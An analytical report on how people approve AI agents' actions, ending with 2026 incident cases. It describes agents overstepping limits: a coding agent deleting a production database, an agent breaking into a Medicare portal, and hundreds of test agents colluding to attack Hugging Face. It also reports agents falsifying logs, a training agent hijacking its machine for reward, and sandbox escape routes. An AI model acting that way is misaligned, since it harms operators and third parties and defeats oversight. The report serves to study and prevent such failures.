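A separate survey also suggests that people who check an agent's work carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did, but the difference isn't reliable. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier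 types of action, such as destructive commands, without close review. All these figures come from volunteers' reports of their own habits.

With experience, many users stop approving each act. jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of another Anthropic study, reports that automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent among those with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent against 5 per cent for newer users. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift may just be people changing a setting they never wanted. The practitioners' study adds that repeated approval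 may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, not growing trust.

### A class of acts in advance

When an operator gives a standing approval, she consents to a description, and therefore to every act that fits it. She can take her time writing the description, but it may cover acts she never thought of.

Anthropic found that, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python. Since the agent can write the program itself, such a rule permits nearly anything. The woman would make a similar mistake if she approved "any payment through the supplier portal" and the agent could add suppliers to the portal.

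A standing approval can also outlast the reasons for it. Erik P proposes defining consent as a revocable authorisation that is "valid only while current", and wants systems to verify its status when an action relies on it. A system can verify that a manager hasn't withdrawn her approval of a supplier, but not whether she would still give it after hearing that the supplier had new owners. An expiry date at least makes her review the approval.

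*Let the Agent Do It?* observes that an agent can also stay within its permissions and still do more than its task required. For example, the invoice agent might pay next month's bills early, with every payment going to a listed supplier and falling within the limits.

Many systems combine standing and per-act approval. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, the agent can edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before it submits a workflow or writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because it could otherwise change its own permissions. Requiring a prompt for those writes is sensible, since one careless approval could let the agent act without asking from then on.

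### Approval by a classifier

Claude Code's "auto mode" sends riskier actions to a classifier, also a language model, instead of asking the user to approve them. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged actions. After a refusal, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

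It isn't obvious what an operator approves when she turns this on. She may be approving whatever the classifier permits. In that case A includes the classifier's mistakes, and E ⊆ A holds trivially, as it does under "any payment the agent considers due". Or she may be approving only the acts she would want, with the classifier as an estimate of those. Then every unwanted act it lets through is an excess act, and the requirement fails. Most people presumably mean the second, in which case a classifier can make excess acts rarer but can't rule them out.

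In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents. It also missed nine (17 per cent) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as covering the act. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't mentioned force-pushing, which can overwrite earlier work.

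Anthropic considers the classifier a clear improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully checks every action. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

An agent and a classifier built on similar models may also fail on the same cases. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI systems that write, defend and test software, gives a formula for this. Let b be the probability that the agent makes an error on a given case, and t the probability that the checker misses such an error. If b and t vary from case to case, and the agent and the checker err independently within each case, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

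E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E[ ] means the average over all cases and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose the agent errs on 10 per cent of invoices and the classifier would miss 10 per cent of errors planted at random. If their difficulties are unrelated, errors get through on 1 per cent of invoices. But suppose all the difficulty lies in one invoice in five, where the agent errs half the time and the classifier misses half the errors. The averages are the same, but now 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, get through. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view isn't independent of it either.

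According to *Accountable partial understanding*, an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility to somebody. For the invoice agent, the responsible person would be the woman. She can explain to the directors how she chose and tested the classifier, but she can't tell them that she decided on the payment.

### The three compared

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three arrangements in an experiment with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

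The first group decided on every action. In the second group, a model approved 8 actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Asked every time | Model first | Standing rules |
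|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of the 7 excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share approved when the person was asked about them | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with standing rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less than the group asked every time (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32). Its difference from the second group wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

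The rules let little through automatically, because people put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 when prompted. Some of the difference in approval rates could arise because the strictest people had chosen "never" and weren't asked, but that can't explain all of it. For the lounge pass, 19 of the 31 people who were asked agreed. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the group asked every time. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

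Nobody's money was at stake. Yan also recruited extra people later for the standing-rules group alone, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Yan judged the actions by the assigned task, not by what people wanted. When 31 people in the standing-rules group were asked whether the agent could phone the airport to confirm the flight, all of them said yes, and they may have been right. If they understood the request, the call wasn't an excess act, because they had approved it beforehand.

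### "Pay the usual suppliers"

Even a careful approval can leave it unclear which acts are approved. Suppose the woman tells the agent to "pay the usual suppliers", and invoices arrive from a paper firm, a cleaning firm and a plumber. The paper firm is on her list, and the company pays it every month. The cleaning firm joined the list last week, and the company has never paid it. The plumber isn't on the list, but she has approved five payments to him this year.

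If "usual" means "on the list", the approved set A₁ contains payments to the paper firm and the cleaners. If it means "paid at least three times in the past year", the approved set A₂ contains payments to the paper firm and the plumber. Both readings are natural, but a payment to the plumber is an excess act under the first and an approved one under the second, and the reverse is true of a payment to the cleaners. An enforcement point can't choose between them, because it has to be given the set it enforces.

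A cautious system could allow only what both readings permit, A₁ ∩ A₂, and ask about the rest. It then stays within her approvals whichever reading she meant. It pays the paper firm at once, and the others wait for her answer. The more readings there are, the fewer acts they all permit. If "usual" might also refer to the usual amounts, an unusually large paper order has to wait too.

Anthropic's classifier similarly treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident from the company's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block such a deletion, because the job might have been somebody else's. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

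Vagueness can also suit the operator, because she can say that she always meant to include the plumber if his work is good, or that he was never on the list if it floods the office. The directors should ask what she could have told them before the payment, and it would help if she had written it down.

### Does a person have to approve each serious act?

One view is that a person should decide on every consequential act. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li and colleagues want checks before irreversible actions, and want whoever signs off to have the evidence, the time and the power to act. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "Approval Gate" that blocks some actions, allows others, and refers the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, because asking a person about every action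 would produce reflexive approvals.

Ghanem gives people a narrower role. They should have authority over the specification that every machine check relies on, remain accountable, and be able to halt the system as a last resort. Machines can do much of the checking. Ghanem cites the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, whose rules banned human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those they found. Waiting for a person to approve each patch would have been slow, and a machine can test many patches itself.

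The power to halt a system is much less useful when the harm takes a second and the person is asleep. The woman could have switched the invoice agent off at any time, but it still paid the €480. Developers who give agents more freedom also don't seem to compensate with more safeguards. Wu and colleagues found no link between the autonomy developers granted and the safeguards they used, and only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

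But Ghanem requires more autonomy to be justified by five criteria: the consequences of the act, whether it is reversible, how urgent it is, whether a machine can verify it, and whether attackers are likely to interfere. A routine payment to a listed supplier is small and the payment service can verify the payee, so it is enough that she controls the list. A change to a supplier's bank details does badly on nearly all the criteria. It can misdirect every later payment, the money may be unrecoverable, the invoice can't prove that the change is genuine, forgers target exactly this step, and the change is seldom urgent. She should approve each change herself, after a phone call, and there should be few enough changes that she can give each one her attention.

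For the routine payments, she can check batches instead. Li and colleagues give a formula for how many steps an agent can take between checks. If each step has at least probability p of being correct, given that the earlier ones were, and she wants at least probability τ that the whole batch is correct, the largest batch is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the agent gets 999 payments in 1,000 right and she wants a 95 per cent chance of a faultless batch, she can let it make 51 payments between checks. This limits how far errors can build up, but it doesn't bring back money that has already gone to the wrong account.

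### Would heavy penalties help?

One response to careless approvers is to punish them when they approve something harmful. There is little direct evidence on whether this works for AI agents. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) has a formal model of penalties and human oversight, but it concerns companies, not individual approvers.

In Bauer's model, a client pays a company to keep people who can rescue the job when an AI system fails. The client can't see whether those people are still any good. The company can show its confidence by promising to pay a penalty after a failure. Let v be the value of the job, θ the probability that the client can establish a failure, K the money the company can actually pay, and m the multiple of the client's loss that a court will enforce. The promise separates capable companies from pretenders only if the penalty P satisfies

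v/θ ≤ P ≤ min(K, mv).

For a €10,000 job where half of all failures can be established, the penalty has to be at least €20,000. A court that enforces only compensation for the actual loss would award at most €10,000, so no promise would work. If the court would enforce penalties of up to three times the loss, and the company has €25,000, any penalty between €20,000 and €25,000 would work.

Heavy penalties are useful here because they help clients identify which companies have kept capable staff. But Bauer assumes that a court will enforce penalties beyond compensation only if it recognises a legitimate interest in keeping that human capability, and that this interest exists only where such promises already work. A market can therefore remain limited to compensation. Bauer calibrates the model instead of estimating it from data, and knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. The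 model also doesn't show whether a fined employee reads more carefully or just refuses approval more often.

A rough calculation suggests what that depends on. Suppose one invoice in 100 is a forgery, and the woman pays a fine of F whenever she approves one. Refusing a genuine invoice costs her c in late fees and complaints, and a phone call that settles whether an invoice is genuine costs her k. On average, approving an invoice unread costs her F/100, refusing it unread costs 0.99c, and phoning costs k.

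Suppose a phone call to check an invoice costs the approver €5 (k) and refusing a valid invoice costs her €20 (c). With a fine of €100, approving an invoice unread costs her only €1 on average, so she doesn't phone. With a fine of €10,000, it costs her €100 on average, so she does. But if she is so busy that a call costs her €30, her cheapest choice is to refuse every invoice, at an average of €19.80 each. A large enough fine stops her from approving invoices unread, but whether she then phones or refuses them all depends on k and c, which a larger fine doesn't change.

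The calculation assumes that she weighs up each invoice, which people on their fiftieth prompt may not do. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people check carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more such approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Heavy users may hear about more problems, but the first difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. If the directors want her to phone suppliers, giving her time for the calls will probably work better than doubling the fine.

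## What happened when AI agents went beyond their approvals?

In three prominent cases from 2026, AI agents working on approved tasks did things nobody had approved. A coding agent deleted a company's database, a research agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and hundreds of agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face. None of the agents asked before acting, so careless approval played no part.

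### A deleted database

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and customer records. In April its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. Developers use staging to test changes before customers get them. Most of what is known comes from Crane's post, which Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes at length.

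The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and its backups, because Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself.

Crane had approved work on staging. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes. He knew which acts he had approved (A) but was wrong about which acts the agent could carry out (E). An operator can easily make this mistake when another company decides what a credential allows.

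Crane published his account on 25 April, about 30 hours after the deletion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, he blamed "systemic failures" at his suppliers. Railway's chief executive replied publicly that such a deletion "1000% shouldn’t be possible", and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both companies later said the data had been restored. Crane's complaint about the token is fair. But the rental companies were PocketOS's customers, so PocketOS owed them its own explanation, including why the agent could read a file containing that token.

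Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote a confession saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken its rules. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will write a plausible explanation on request whether or not it is accurate. But the confession quotes one of those rules, which forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover the most destructive thing the agent could do, which is the usual weakness of a list of forbidden acts.

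A token that worked only for domains would have prevented this deletion, provided the agent couldn't reach a more powerful credential. Crane also complained that Railway didn't require anyone to type "DELETE" first, but that would have helped less than it seems because an agent can type the word. The confirmation would have to come from a person, through a channel the agent can't use. Backups stored elsewhere would have made the deletion much less serious without preventing it.

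### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

In June OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model without the safeguards its public models have. It gave one agent a research question about medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses papers that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

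Academics use the portal for aggregated figures, so looking something up there was within the task. When the portal rejected some of the agent's requests, the agent broke in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence". He also called the impact relatively minor.

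OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. The agency's staff read the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the prime minister told the public later that month.

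The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay. The papers also show that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to look for other flaws, but his plan meant that the first body to receive an answer was trying to decide when everyone else would get one.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the start of his appearance before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He defended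 neither reason, and said OpenAI would now notify people even when it had only partial information.

Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This shows a weakness in defining answerability as a duty to explain an act to those entitled to ask. Services Australia was entitled to ask, but it didn't know there was anything to ask about. When only the operator can detect an act, the duty achieves very little unless it includes telling the people affected.

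The inquiry provided the information and questioning that accountability requires, but no judgement has been reached. In October, the government was reviewing whether the breach had broken Australian law and considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Information Age now expects dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

OpenAI could have prevented the breach by giving the agent saved copies of public pages, so that nothing the agent sent reached the live server. It has since confined its high-risk research work to a cached service of roughly this kind. But some sites build their tables on request, so a saved copy may not include the table the agent needs. A list of permitted websites wouldn't have prevented the breach, because anyone compiling one for this task would have included the Medicare portal.

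Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. They probably should, since other people's agents may attack them deliberately. But that advice leaves organisations to limit agents whose actions they never approved.

OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. Kwon told the inquiry that this had allowed OpenAI to report another hack, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. That was much sooner than it reported the earlier hack, but the alarm didn't prevent the new one.

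### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that each agent was instructed to exploit its target only through one specified flaw, and was warned that any other method would fail.

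About 1,200 agents nevertheless found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents to a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

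Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages came from that group. The agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but their messages show they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had got them, so they went looking for information about the program. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

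Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate its agents. It linked them to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI disclosed this far sooner than in the Medicare case, but still ten days after the attack began.

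Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, one internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident didn't grasp the significance of the messages between agents. Much as at Knight Capital, the information was available, but no one stopped the system because of it.

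OpenAI gave its fullest answer on 26 August in a long technical report. METR published its own findings the same day, after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed the seven questions with them, and could remove confidential details. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence of what the agents did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the tests in June.

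METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. It had far too much material to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR caught several errors in the model's work and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. METR also says that some of its drafting was influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

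The two reports seem to disagree about whether the logs were falsified. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to falsify records of agents' actions, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it, all apparently small trials. The two organisations may be referring to different records, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report when it wrote its own. Still, an operator who has to explain what an agent did needs a log that the agent can't write to, and OpenAI should clarify whether it had one.

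The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents used a shared internal service to reach the internet. Gu and Zhu's condition that nothing bypasses the supervisor was therefore not met. To make the attack impossible, OpenAI would have had to run the test on machines with no direct or indirect path to the internet and load all the software beforehand. It has since removed the shared service from that environment.

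This complicates the earlier account of E, because E also depends on how good an agent is at finding flaws that nobody knew about. A sandbox that holds one model may not hold its successor, so an operator needs to retest the limits on the system whenever she changes the model.

### Training a model to stay within limits

In the small sample of transcripts METR checked for this, the agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, so the attack wasn't the result of misread instructions. Models of this kind write out their reasoning as they work, and one agent wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

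Training had probably made this worse. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. In one training exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received its reward. Training that rewards a result without checking how the agent got it can teach the agent to do things its operator would forbid.

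Better guidance can also make such behaviour much rarer with little effort. After the attack, OpenAI repeated the test with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products, and in preliminary experiments the tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut in participation in the July attack would have left seven agents instead of 700. Seven might not have got far, because the agents relied heavily on one another's discoveries, but a single agent breached the Medicare portal.

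A developer can test for such behaviour in simulation, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a newer model completes an attack outside its assigned scope in 20 per cent of runs, and an older one in 5 per cent. The newer model may be more inclined to ignore its scope, or it may attempt such attacks as often as the older one but succeed more often. An operator has reason to worry either way, but someone training the model needs to know which explanation is right, because more respect for limits would help with the first problem but not the second.

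Since the attack, OpenAI has announced stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's lifecycle, and says it will pace capabilities when its safeguards need to catch up. It matters that these requirements apply before release, because holding back a model protects the public from customers' agents but not from the developer's own. Unreleased models carried out the Medicare breach and most of the attack on Hugging Face.

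Limits outside the model stopped some acts regardless of how the agents reasoned. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face machine and could read information about it, but the system denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, the remaining agents found that their credentials no longer worked. But OpenAI's sandbox, another limit outside the model, failed.

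The cases show that a model can state a limit correctly and still exceed it, but they don't show how much effort should go into training and how much into enforcement. Finding that out would take an experiment that varied each while holding the other fixed. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whatever the model had learned. Training matters more where nobody can write a precise check, or where an agent might find a flaw in the check. Giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible would also help, since OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and took greater risks the longer they worked.

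### Why three cases don't give a rate

Even within the Hugging Face attack, the share of agents that went beyond their approvals depends heavily on which agents are counted. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of them, and if there were more, the share was smaller. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in. The first figure is low because agents seldom found the board, while the second shows how agents behaved once they were there. The agents also copied one another's methods, so they did not act independently, and for some purposes the attack counts as one event rather than 700.

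These cases are also unrepresentative. The PocketOS case is known because the company's founder wrote a post that drew more than 6.8 million views. A company that restored its data from a backup would probably have told nobody. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search old records. Both of OpenAI's cases involved models with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how its ordinary products behave.

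OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, after a review that covered billions of runs. These figures are a poor basis for calculating an incident rate, because many of the runs may have had no way to reach an outside system, one organisation may have suffered several incidents, and the search was still going on in October. Finding out afterwards what agents did is also expensive. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

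Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. This finding is useful, but it covers only Australian government websites, and Anthropic's agents have hacked other organisations.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. To estimate how often such incidents happen, the companies would also have to count the runs in which nothing went wrong and record what access each agent had.

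## What if approved acts combine, or several parties share control?

Even if the woman's payment service blocks every payment outside her approvals, the company can still come to harm. Several approved payments can add up to something she would have refused, and one approved payment can have an effect she never considered. The service can also refuse a payment that the company badly needs.

### Three payments of €400

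Suppose a listed supplier sends a bill for €1,200. The €500 limit stops the agent from paying it in one payment, so the agent makes three payments of €400. The day's total is well under the €2,000 daily limit, and the service permits all three. But she set the €500 limit because she wanted to look at large bills herself, and the agent has paid one she never saw.

None of these payments was an excess act, because her rules allowed the whole sequence. The rules just didn't express what she wanted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this a cumulative violation, which a system can recognise only by relating a proposed act to earlier ones. A payment to a banned recipient is a local violation, which the system can recognise from the payment alone.

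The usual fix is to limit sequences of acts. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that permits a tool call only if the calls so far and the new one together form the beginning of a sequence the policy allows. Its rules can store a value from one step and compare it with a later one, so a rule could refuse a payment with the same invoice number as the one before it. The woman could also cap the total paid on any one invoice at €500. Either rule would stop the agent from splitting this bill, but neither would stop it from paying a supplier who sends three €400 invoices for one delivery. A weekly cap for each supplier would, but it would also delay payments to a paper firm that had made three genuine deliveries.

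Any simple limit on sequences of acts lets some unwanted combinations through. EU rules allow banks to skip an extra identity check on contactless card payments of up to €50, within a running limit. The European Banking Authority confirms that a bank may set this limit at either €150 in total or five payments. A thief can spend €250 in five payments of €50 if the bank counts payments, or make twenty payments of €5 if it adds up amounts.

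The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Simplified Acquisition Procedures* come closer to what the woman wants. They forbid officials to break up a purchase "merely to" stay under a threshold. An auditor can ask an official why there were three orders, but adding up amounts won't show a payment service why a purchase was split. *Sapien* allows conditions written in ordinary language, which a language model judges. This might catch more split bills, but the limit would be only as reliable as the model's judgement.

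### An effect nobody approved

Suppose the company's account holds €900, and the tax office will collect €700 on Friday. The agent pays a listed supplier €480, which leaves €420. The tax payment then fails, even though the agent paid the right supplier and stayed within every limit.

A limit on effects would have prevented this. Before allowing a payment, the service would calculate the balance it would leave and refuse if that was less than the company already owed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a more general system, Sentinel, which keeps a model of an organisation's people, files and permissions. It simulates a proposed act's effect on that model and checks the result against seven rules. This is useful when the relevant facts aren't in anything the agent has read, for instance that the person it is about to share a file with has left the project.

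Like Gu and Zhu's proof, Sentinel's formal guarantees can hold only for what its model contains. If nobody had entered Friday's tax payment, the simulated balance would have looked healthy. Somebody also has to keep the model up to date, which may be more work than approving payments.

Checks on effects can also refuse acts they should allow. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested four checks that read a database before letting an agent change it. Without them, 78 per cent of a low-cost agent's failures left a wrong record and produced no error message. With all four, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, completed 42.0 per cent of tasks, up from 29.6 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from one check, which fired 161 times and was right every time. Another was right only 5 per cent of the time. An operator who looked only at the overall improvement would probably have kept both.

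Effects that depend on other people are even harder to limit. A supplier who gets paid early might use the money to buy out a competitor and then raise its prices, and no payment service could predict that. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* disclaims any guarantee about side effects that its system can't observe. If the system's record of the relevant events is incomplete, it returns "unknown" instead of "allowed". The woman could have every "unknown" sent to her, but she would then get more prompts and might read them less carefully.

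### When refusing does the damage

The midnight plumber case shows how inaction can cause harm. A pipe bursts, and the plumber wants a €300 deposit before he sets out. The service refuses because he isn't on the list, and the office floods. The agent still met the subset requirement throughout, because that requirement never requires it to act.

The principle that an operator answers for everything her agent does wouldn't literally cover the flood, because the agent did nothing. But the directors would ask why nobody could pay a plumber at night, and the reason is a rule she wrote. It therefore makes sense for her to answer also for refusals that her own rules cause.

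The solution is a safe fallback, something the agent may always do when the service refuses an act. It might phone her or shut off the water with a remotely controlled valve. Calling won't help if she is asleep, and neither will the valve if the pipe has burst upstream of it. She could instead allow €300 for any plumber in an emergency, but then a forger could get the money just by inventing a burst pipe. Some systems can't safely do nothing. If software controls a moving car, for example, somebody has to decide beforehand where and how it should stop.

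Badly written limits can block nearly all useful work. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a company-built program that turns a written policy into automatic checks on an agent's tool calls. They ran the checks on records of an agent that had worked without them. One check from the development stage would have refused 95.9 per cent of the calls in runs that had completed their tasks. The test flagged none of the checks used in the final evaluation. Running a payment rule on last year's records would likewise show whether it blocks routine bills, but not how it would work in a flood if there wasn't one last year.

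### If everyone has a veto

So far only the woman has set limits. In practice, the model's provider, the company that deploys the agent and the person using it may each set some, and so may the operators of other agents it deals with. Let P be the set of acts that the provider permits, D the deploying company's set and U the user's. If each party can enforce its limits, the agent can carry out only the acts in

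P ∩ D ∩ U.

For example, the provider might forbid buying weapons, the company might let the agent spend up to €500 with listed suppliers, and a site manager who uses the agent might limit it to building materials. The agent can then order €400 of cement from a listed supplier. If the supplier's agent also sets conditions, the set of possible orders stays the same or shrinks.

Limiting the system to acts that all three parties allow doesn't settle who answers if the cement turns out to be the wrong kind. The manager asked for cement, the company listed the supplier, and the provider only refrained from forbidding the order. Any of them could have stopped the order, but if it had been refused, none could have put it through alone.

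Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, study this asymmetry. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. Their main example is the launch of American Minuteman missiles. The president has to order the launch, and then two officers have to turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped the launch. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses the term "diffusion" for cases like this, where at least two parties are responsible for one outcome. If the president gives the order and the officers don't turn their keys, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, since neither officer could have ensured a launch alone.

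Naumov and Tao consider yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what the others have done so far. They prove that such gaps are absent if and only if every possible course of the decision includes a point at which one party can secure either outcome. They call this an elected dictatorship. For example, a dean who may decide a question or pass it to a committee remains responsible even if the committee decides. A chair's casting vote isn't enough, because if two senators agree, the chair never votes, and neither senator could have secured the opposite result alone.

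If the site manager and the company must both approve an emergency payment, neither is responsible in this sense when the plumber goes unpaid. The company could fix this by letting one on-call director approve or refuse such payments alone. She would also need a way to pay without the agent, in case the provider's model refused the task.

The gap is smaller than it sounds, because Naumov and Tao's definition concerns who could have secured a different outcome. An officer who didn't turn his key couldn't have launched the missiles alone, but he can still explain why he didn't turn it.

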